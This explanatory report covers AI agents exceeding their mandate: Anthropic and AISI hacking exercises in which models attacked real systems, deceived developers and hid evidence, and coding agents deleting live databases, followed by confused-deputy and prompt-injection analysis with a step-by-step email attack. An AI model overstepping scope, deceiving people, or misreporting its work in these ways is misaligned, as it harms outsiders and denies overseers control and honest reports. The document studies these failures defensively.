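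The second model was an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for the target, the model found the internet and ran a long series of tests to see whether it was real. It decided it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then assumed that the machines near its old target were exercises assigned to other competitors, attacked several and got into one. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

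After some 1,800 actions against the intended target, a fictional company, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name. It never claimed that its surroundings were simulated. It described the company's site as real and the people in the database as real users, then downloaded their records and deleted an account. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names were similar and it could reach the site from the exercise network. The same mistake occurred in three other runs of the exercise.

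The remaining incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to give up. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside party's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's private information. Its reasoning never addressed whether it had authority to do this, and in 87% of its reasoning passages it described the attacks as part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this case less closely than the others and finds it less worrying, largely because the model tried to stop.

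### Rerunning the transcripts with edited evidence

A single transcript doesn't show what would have changed the model's behaviour, so Anthropic's researchers investigated this by resampling. They cut a transcript off at a chosen point, edited the evidence available to the model, and had it continue from there many times. If the model behaves differently when only one detail has changed, that detail probably mattered. When a continuation ran for several steps, another Claude model simulated the tools' responses.

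| Model | What the researchers added or changed | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | Continued its out-of-scope actions about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns from the point where it chose its plan |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated route in 22% of reruns |
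| Internal research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | Backed off in 0% of reruns, compared with 5.5% before the change |
| Internal research model | A thought, placed in its reasoning, that the situation was real | Backed off in 100% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Engaged with the real site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
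| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the site that access was not permitted | Engaged with the site in 23% of reruns, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's message prohibiting access | Engaged with the site in 0% of reruns |

Signs that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. At the point where it chose its plan, these signs raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the next step as often as it did without them. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

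Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of that made no difference. It did respond to evidence about authority, and the notice from the site cut its more aggressive actions, such as changing data or trying to get around a login, from 21% of reruns to 2%. An operator who could add only one sentence to both models' instructions would do better to say which systems they may touch than which are real, since a rule about scope applies whether or not the systems are real.

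Such a rule also works better when the model has just read it. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, shortly before Mythos 5 took a harmful action. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the internal research model and Opus 4.7. A limit stated once at the start of a 30-hour run may be much less effective by the time it is needed.

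Resampling makes the internal research model's decision to stop much less reassuring. In reruns from the point where it had recognised the real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same, independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But Anthropic points out that the decisions may be correlated, in which case a model that has not stopped early might never stop.

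This model was much more likely to give up when the researchers changed its instructions to let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It gave up within four turns every time when started from the point where its target went down, and within ten turns 40% of the time when started from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real. In another experiment, the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real and did not give it this option. It never attacked the real systems, but it always looked for another target that might be simulated.

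The researchers resampled the model's responses without rerunning the whole session, so the model often started from a record in which it had already misbehaved and may have just continued that behaviour. This weakness affects all these figures, so the comparisons between edited and unedited versions are more trustworthy than any single rate.

### Whether Mythos 5 believed its own explanation

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test how well the evidence supported this, the researchers showed each of its tool outputs to fresh copies of the model, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly judged about 1% that way. It had attributed 72% to a simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

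This gap somewhat overstates the bias. Anthropic had told Mythos 5 that there was no internet, and a reasonable reader who trusted that statement would also discount signs to the contrary. The copies were not given that statement. The internal research model had received the same false information and still labelled 31% of its observations as real during its period of testing, compared with 66% for fresh copies. This comparison is also imperfect, because the 31% covers only the stretch in which the model was actively debating the question.

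The change in the model's answers over time is harder to explain as an honest mistake. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that possibility. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when it published the package, even though the model had kept collecting evidence that the internet was real.

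Late in the run, the rate jumped back to about 40%, just after the harness had compacted the transcript by replacing its long history with a summary that would fit in the model's input. This suggests that the accumulated text had been sustaining the belief, but it is weak evidence because an earlier compaction had no such effect.

Mythos 5 also answered differently depending on who it thought would read the answer. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or narrowed its actions 7% of the time. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when asked why it was going ahead, it called that estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

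Even if Mythos 5 had sincerely estimated the risk at 5%, going ahead would have been reckless. An agent that accepts a 5% risk of attacking strangers will, on average, attack them once in every twenty such decisions. Mythos 5 could have reduced the uncertainty by testing its surroundings, as the internal research model did, but it never did so systematically.

The researchers also used interpretability tools, which are meant to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the output of one such tool described the environment as real, although the model had written nothing to that effect. The output of these tools is sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was aware of being dishonest.

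Opus 4.7 made a simpler mistake. When asked whether it had authority to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted that authority and whether it extended to a real company's live system, it conceded every time that the authority did not extend that far. It evidently knew enough to answer correctly, but when the researchers replayed the key moments, it questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns.

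### Anthropic's change of view

In July Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew about to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", on the grounds that the models had arguably been reasonable to believe the prompt. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it realised its target was real.

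By September Anthropic had abandoned the first judgement and qualified the second. It now holds that the models were misaligned, and that what Claude wrote did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also maintains that the models pursued only the assigned task and never tried to hide evidence of what they had done, and that the behaviour is an extreme case of faults it had already reported in earlier models.

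Anthropic was assessing its own products, but it has signed an agreement for an outside check by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement gives METR access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents yet. METR has encountered similar conduct before. According to The Decoder, a May 2026 METR report based on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

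### Newer models in a simulated version

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the hacking exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope, and tested several models on it. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

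These figures show uneven progress. The newest models did better than Mythos 5 but no better than two of its predecessors, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which did something severely harmful in only 21% and 22% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%. OpenAI's progress has also been uneven. AISI, the UK institute that tested Astra's respect for scope, reported in September that Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did.

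The absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in practice, because an automated auditor ran the exercise and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic also does not know how often real work involves an impossible task or unclear permission.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only when they had written that the environment was fake, which was true. They may have concluded this from clumsy details that gave the simulation away, in which case the conclusion was justified. But if they concluded it because the task was otherwise impossible, they might also treat the real internet as fake. These cases are hard to tell apart in a simulation, because the belief is correct in both.

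Anthropic also gave models ordinary programming and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, at 70%. Some models therefore try to work around limits in ordinary tasks as well as in hacking exercises, where breaking in is the goal.

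### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. It also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted prompt injections for other AI systems to find. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. One agent also left accounts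 and public notes that later agents found and used.

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had granted internet access on purpose, so that the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker, and nobody had told the agents that they were offline. Some of AISI's task prompts were still misleading, because they suggested that the agent had to go beyond the exercise's scope to solve it. But some agents went beyond the scope even when their instructions were correct.

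The test prompt set out which systems the agents could attack, but it did not explain what they could use the internet for. OpenAI (2026), describing the test in August, reports that the prompt identified the simulated networks that were in scope and named several systems that were not. This is consistent with AISI's report that it did not specifically tell the agents to stay off the open internet or to refrain from manipulating people. OpenAI acknowledges the gap about internet use and adds that AISI meant to authorise attacks only inside the simulated networks.

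After reading the prompt, which AISI has published, the security writer Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had broken no rules but had found loopholes in them, like a genie granting a wish. A comment under his post quotes a line of the prompt that encouraged persistence: "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". OpenAI had found that this kind of emphasis could increase overstepping in GPT-5.6 Sol.

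Schneier reads the wording correctly, but a mandate also includes what the principal reasonably implies. AISI had named the networks to attack and provided internet access for fetching tools. A human contractor with those instructions would not conclude that they could deceive a stranger into running malicious code. The prompt did not address such deception, which explains how the agent could justify it but does not make it authorised.

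### Mistake, motivated reasoning or a badly built test

There are three ways to read these incidents. The models may have been sincerely mistaken about where they were. They may have reasoned towards the conclusion that suited the task. Or the testers may have built tests that made these incidents inevitable, so that the results are weak evidence about the models.

The testers' errors were part of the cause. The programmer Willison (2026) found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and put no restrictions on their network access. Models from different developers made the same mistake. OpenAI reports that, in one of Irregular's exercises, an OpenAI model attacked a real website because its address matched the fictional target's name, much as Opus 4.7 had done.

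But a bad test cannot explain why the models behaved so differently. The 19 unsanctioned actions AISI recorded came from 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. This was not a controlled comparison, and the faulty prompts may not have been spread evenly across the models. Still, Mythos 5 also stood out in Anthropic's replication, where every model faced the same kind of scenario.

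Sincere error fits the internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 best. The internal research model tried hard to find out where it was, and when questioned afterwards it always conceded at least some bias. It concluded that it was in a simulation in 75% of replays of the same evidence, so its error was not innocent, but it was at least open to correction. The early Opus 4.6 tried to stop but could not. Opus 4.7 was mistaken about its authority and stayed mistaken because it did not check.

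Mythos 5 provides the strongest evidence of motivated reasoning. Its stated belief grew firmer as the evidence against it accumulated, and changing the belief did not change its behaviour. AISI's incident adds to this evidence because the agent there could not blame a false statement about the internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", which it thought likely. GitHub hosts the open-source project. The agent nevertheless appears to have settled on a narrower convenient belief, that the developers on the site were part of the scenario.

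The cover-up in AISI's incident is ambiguous evidence that the agent knew it was doing wrong. An agent that took the developers for characters in an exercise might deceive them as part of the exercise. AISI says it cannot yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed.

A plain statement that the host was real stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package, which suggests it was not indifferent to real harm. It seems to have needed an excuse to upload, but to have accepted a very weak one. Calling its reasoning "motivated" here means that the conclusion depended on the task, not necessarily that the model knew the truth and lied about it.

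### Where the habit may come from

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. One possible cause is that models do much of their training in simulated environments. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest on a mock website and justified it by reasoning that the website was fake. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Many of these tasks had faults that made the intended solution unavailable.

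The model was right about those websites. A model with this history may tend to assume it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure, and may have learned that bad conduct is acceptable there. But the behaviour became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently.

Biased reasoning probably doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's conduct either. Anthropic scored its models for biased reasoning in twelve simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5's median score of 4 was better than those of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, yet both of those models did severe harm far less often in the replicated hacking exercise. Something else, perhaps the recklessness that Anthropic lists separately, must have made Mythos 5 more likely to act on its excuses.

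Anthropic probably made matters worse by leaving some exercises out of Mythos 5's training. These exercises teach a model to respect boundaries, for instance by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure. Anthropic trained one version with the exercises and another without them, and the second version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, its alignment scores were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. When it later continued training a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 with a wider set of them, the median score for biased reasoning was 2 instead of 4.

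## Credentials and permissions that reach further than the task

The Claude models in those hacking exercises worked for hours to break into other people's systems, but an agent doing an ordinary job can cause serious damage in seconds because it often already has the permission it needs. In April 2026 a coding agent, with no attacker involved, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their bookings. The agent ran into an obstacle, found an accessible credential and used it to request the deletion, which the hosting company's system accepted and PocketOS could not reverse.

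### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the next day, while the data was still missing. The hosting company, Railway, responded a few days later with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Crane and Railway disagree about who was at fault, but their accounts match on most of the technical facts and reproduce the same command.

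On Friday 24 April, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system where engineers try out changes. One part of the system offered login details that didn't match what another part expected. The agent decided to fix this credential mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that holds a database. Wiping and recreating a test database can clear a fault like this, but nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

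To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that a program sends with a request to prove whose account it is using. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but it also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, the interface through which programs send requests to Railway. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this when he created the token.

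The agent then sent one request with the token, the delete command and a volume's identifier. The volume held the live database. Railway's API checked that the token was valid and deleted the volume at once. Crane puts the time at nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though an agent's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence.

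Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had used the same command and picked the wrong one of two volumes (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee explained that the API bypasses the website's safeguard. The customer says they chose the volume personally, so the missing delay could harm users who make such mistakes themselves as well as those whose agents make them.

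Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. The caveats at the end of Railway's documentation page *Backups* include the sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The newest other copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

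Later accounts confuse the timing. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage. But 30 hours was how long Crane had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data, and by then his customers were working again from the old backup. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) of ABC News implies that the deletion happened on the Saturday, but that was the day Crane posted about it. Leib also reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, so PocketOS seems to have lacked its recent data for about two days.

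Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men getting in touch. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got everything back. He explains that Railway keeps offsite copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the website.

Crane could not have planned on this rescue, because customers can't rely on a backup they don't know exists and can't restore themselves. On 14 April, Railway's support bot had told mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), in *Volume accidentally overwritten*, that the company had no such snapshots beyond the backups customers set up themselves. Later, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the customer docrocket-mad got a reply in Railway's forum that Railway could do nothing, and cited the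 PocketOS recovery to ask for another look.

### Which controls would have stopped it

| What happened | What would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent hit a credential mismatch and chose to delete a volume | Stopping to ask Crane |
| It searched unrelated files and found a token | A sandbox without those files, or a store for tokens that the agent cannot read |
| A token made for web addresses could also delete volumes | A token that works only for web addresses |
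| Railway deleted the live volume on a single request | A delay before deletion, or a confirmation that the agent cannot supply itself |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | A recent copy elsewhere, which the same token cannot delete |

The controls near the bottom of the table are more dependable than those near the top. If the agent had not found this token, it might have found another, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it searched hidden stores of credentials to keep a job running. A delay or a separate backup works however the agent gets access. Both greatly reduce the loss when an unauthorised attempt succeeds, though neither makes success less likely.

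Railway chose the delay. Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too, as do deletions of backups. A delay also suits customers whose scripts delete things automatically, since nobody has to confirm each request.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane writes that they cannot be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, and that the token in this case was the broadest kind. He concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to pick.

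On this evidence, Crane was wrong about environments but largely right about operations. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a program may act. He mentions limits on what it may do only for OAuth, a system that lets outside apps act for a user. PocketOS made its token to manage the live service's web addresses, which would presumably have required access to the live project, so even a project token might have let the agent delete the live database. A token limited to staging would have protected the database, but would not have worked for managing those addresses.

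PocketOS had also relied on written rules. The agent's standing instructions, as the agent quoted them, banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, and the rule was written to prevent a different kind of accident. But the deletion went against the spirit of the rule, and the agent later counted it as a breach. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the tokens and the API have to enforce the limits.

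Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's connector for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of operations and short-lived tokens that nobody has to store on disk. The connector does not stop an agent that can still read an old token in a file from going straight to the API, which is how the PocketOS agent got past Railway's existing safeguards. Abdelwahab's claim that with the connector "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

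### Other deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, lost a live database while building an app with an agent from the company Replit. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and according to SaaStr he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But nothing in Replit's system enforced the freeze.

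This agent's ordinary access was enough to delete the live data because the app used the same database for testing, which Lemkin had not realised. The missing control was a separate test database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate test and live databases. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a development database by default. Lemkin recovered the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version, although the agent had told him that he could not.

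On the night of 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs free data engineering courses, while the founder, Alexey Grigorev, was watching. He described the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published that March. Grigorev was using the agent to run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a state file that lists everything it manages, and he had left that file on his old computer.

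Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the existing system and began building duplicates of all of it. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live system. It then said that running Terraform's destroy command would be cleaner than deleting items one at a time. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. The command removed the database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic backups that he could see.

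Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake produced the duplicates, but Grigorev's account shows that the agent destroyed the live system only because it had since swapped the state files. An approval gate might not have helped, because Grigorev was in effect the approver and did not know what the command would affect. Deletion protection would probably have saved the live database, because it makes the cloud provider refuse to delete a database until someone switches the setting off.

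Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored it after about 24 hours. One table had 1,943,200 rows. He has since turned on deletion protection and moved the state file to shared storage. Every night, a script restores the latest backup into a fresh database and checks that it can read the data. He also now runs all Terraform commands himself.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, which included examples of the model deleting things without being asked. Later that month, Codex users began reporting that the model had deleted their files. The investor Matt Shumer said he had lost almost all the files on his Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos said the model had emptied a live database by running destructive tests on it. A third user, Joey Kudish, recovered his files from backups, eWeek reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting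 Files, Production Data*.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, investigated what he called a handful of reports. He said the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox and no automatic reviewer checking risky commands (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model would try to make a temporary folder by changing HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and would then delete the personal folder by mistake. This fits Shumer's loss but not Lemos's, in which tests emptied a database.

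Techzine reported in *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* that OpenAI would change the model's standing instructions, steer more users towards safer settings and add further safeguards. A sandbox, the missing control, would have protected the user's personal folder from deletion whatever caused the mistake.

Scripts that agents write can do the same damage. *Codex deleted S3 storage, leaving 34KB of 3TB of data* (dev.ua) describes a developer who had Codex write a script to compare a database's list of files with those in cloud storage and delete any unreferenced files. The script deleted nearly everything, though the developer recovered the data. A trial run that only listed the files it would delete might have exposed the error.

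The agents in these cases went wrong in different ways. The PocketOS agent chose a deletion that nobody had requested, Replit's agent ignored a ban, Grigorev's agent had permission to delete some things but deleted others too, and Codex apparently named the wrong folder. Training a model to respect limits might help with the first two, but it would help less when an agent is mistaken about what a command will delete. A narrower permission would have helped in all four cases, so it matters why people rarely grant one.

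### Why agents have such broad permissions

A coding agent on a developer's computer usually runs under that developer's user account. Without a sandbox, the operating system cannot distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's own. This gives the agent ambient authority, meaning it can open every file the developer can open and use every login saved on the machine, whether or not the task requires them.

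Some of those files contain tokens. A script that updates a website at night has to authenticate when nobody is there to type a password, so developers store a long-lived token where the script can read it. This was already risky because a thief could copy the token. An agent that the developer has allowed onto the machine can read it too, and may search for it when something fails.

The tokens themselves are often much too powerful, but until recently this mattered less. Abdelwahab describes Railway's API as a simple contract in which a program proves its identity, requests an operation and gets it. Deployment scripts have relied on that contract for years. Such a script runs the same few commands each time, so even if its token can also delete a database, the script normally won't use it to do so. An agent chooses its commands as it works and could use any power the token has, so the same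 token can be dangerous when an agent has access to it.

Narrow permissions also take time and money, usually a little every day, but they help only when something goes wrong, which may never happen. Before his accident, Grigorev had put a new website on the same infrastructure as his course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user said they had turned on full access because Codex could not create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts. The user later found about 240 GB of data missing.

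Permissions also tend to grow, because people complain when they are wrongly refused access but, as Saltzer and Schroeder noticed, often don't when they have too much. Administrators add a permission after each complaint and are seldom prompted to remove one. An agent that changes its plan halfway may need still more permissions, and a user who has already approved several extra ones that day will be tempted to grant everything at once.

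For these reasons, safer defaults probably do more good than advice. Railway already offered narrower tokens, but PocketOS still ended up with the broadest kind. Replit now gives customers a separate development database by default. Madden (2026) goes further in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, arguing that these disasters are failures of the tools, not the agents. He was writing for Prisma, which makes database tools, so he has an interest in that conclusion. Better tools could have prevented most of the losses described here, but models given identical tools and permissions overstep at quite different rates, so the choice of agent matters too.

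### What incident reports can establish

An incident report can show that a particular failure is possible and how it happened. The PocketOS case is unusually good evidence because the customer and the hosting company, which had reason to disagree, both confirmed the token, the command and the missing delay. Grigorev's account is credible because he blames himself and gives a timeline.

Most reports come from one upset party with incomplete information. In a post, Crane quotes a reply from Cooper soon after the deletion, then complains that Cooper has not personally responded in public. Crane also describes three months of reservations as gone, which was reasonable to believe on the Saturday but no longer true by the end of the weekend. Some reports have never had a second account to check them against. For example, lasertiger says in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed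 containers* that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Sol caused more than $10,000 of damage after being asked to restart a server.

Dramatic incidents are also more likely to be publicised. Crane's post, which described a nine-second deletion and included a written confession, had more than 6.8 million views within days. Nobody posts about an agent that deletes a test table which someone recreates in a minute, and a company that loses its customers' data for good may prefer to keep quiet. The owners at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club eventually got their data back, which could be typical of such accidents or only of those that people are willing to describe.

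These reports can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents finished without an accident. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, writes that every reported Codex deletion happened in full-access mode without a sandbox, which is a stronger claim than Sottiaux's "most commonly". Even if Vaughan is right, this doesn't by itself show that full-access mode is riskier, because the same pattern would appear if nearly everyone used it. The better argument for the sandbox is that it blocks changes outside the folders it allows, which anyone can test directly.

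Incident collections have similar limits. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and groups those about the same event under one number. Its *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, with three reports, and its *SaaStr* page lists the Replit deletion as incident 1152, with five. The incident numbers cover all kinds of AI harm, so they are not a count of agents' mistakes, and the number of reports depends on how much people wrote and submitted. The OECD monitor labels its summary of the PocketOS case as AI-generated, which may explain why it gives the 30 hours of waiting as a 30-hour outage.

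Other counts draw on narrower groups. After Crane's post, the programmer Herb Sutter used *Poll* to ask his blog's readers whether they had seen agents do harm, such as deleting live data or acting after being told not to. Readers who have seen such harm are more likely to answer. METR's count of 44 incidents covers only deliberate action, which would exclude a mistake with a folder name.

OpenAI's monitoring of its employees' coding tasks comes closer to providing a rate because it counts all the tasks, but it does not give a separate figure for destructive accidents. To produce one, companies would have to record every deletion their agents attempt, including those that a control blocks or someone reverses, and publish the total number of tasks.

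## How outsiders turn an agent's authority to their own ends

The deletions at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club involved no attacker. But if an agent's account lets it delete a live database by mistake, an outsider who finds a way to make the agent send the command can delete the database too. An agent used this way is called a confused deputy, a term from a story about a much simpler program.

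### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy recalled an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could use Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging output.

The compiler kept its own statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT, where SYSX is the name of a directory. Tymshare's engineers therefore gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the compiler wrote over the billing records.

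Hardy considers several repairs and finds a flaw in each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to use them. It could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Even if the compiler's licence were narrowed to let it write only to (SYSX)STAT, a customer could name that file and destroy the statistics.

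In Hardy's analysis, the underlying fault is that the compiler had authority from two sources. The customer gave it authority to write the debugging output, and Tymshare gave it authority to write the statistics. When the compiler opened a file, it could not specify which authority it was using, so the operating system accepted either. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between them. This would have prevented the accident, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protection.

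Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. Under the old system, a customer gave the compiler a file's name, and the compiler opened the file with its own authority. With capabilities, the customer has to supply a capability for the file, so a customer who has none for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to write to it. The compiler uses its own separate capability to write the statistics. Hardy had feared that capabilities would take up most of a computer's storage, but his company's systems were usually smaller than comparable ones because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms.

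### From the compiler to the agent

An agent that reads email or web pages is in a similar position, because it acts with its user's permissions while reading text by people who have none. But the compiler treated the customer's input only as a file name, whereas a language model receives the user's request, the standing instructions and a stranger's web page as one stretch of text, any part of which can influence what it does next. The harness can label each part, but the model must have learned to follow the labels, and it may not always do so.

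Prompt injection exploits this. Suppose Emily, whose agent deleted her promotional emails, asks it to summarise her unread messages. An attack could go as follows:

1. A stranger sends Emily an email containing a paragraph meant for her agent. The stranger needs no password, only a way to put text where the agent will read it.
2. The agent opens the email, and the harness adds the paragraph to the model's input.
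3. The model treats the paragraph as if it came from Emily.
4. The model writes a tool call that forwards her recent invoices to an outside address. The mail server sees Emily's account forwarding Emily's mail, which it allows.
5. The invoices leave the company, and the log attributes the transfer to Emily.

Training can make the third step less likely, but controls on the fourth step work whether or not the model is fooled. If the harness had given the agent only the capability to read the inbox, the agent could not have forwarded anything, even if the model had believed every word of the paragraph. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites an experiment that illustrates the difference. When only the instructions restricted which tools an agent could use, between 48.5% and 68.5% of its calls were unauthorised across the tests. Listing the permitted tools in the instructions reduced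 this to between 4.0% and 37.0%, and removing the forbidden tools from the agent's view reduced it to zero.

Capabilities help less when the task itself needs the dangerous power. If Emily asks the agent to answer her messages, it must be able to send mail, and an attacker can try to change the recipient or the contents with planted text. The harness could limit each capability to replying to one sender, but the agent might still copy something confidential from another message into the reply. Preventing that requires a control that tracks where information came from and where it may go.

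The third and fourth steps may also be far apart in time. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page and saved the planted instructions to its memory. It later recalled them on other websites and got past permission checks there. By then, nobody checking the page the agent was viewing would have found the attack.

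### Commands and false permissions

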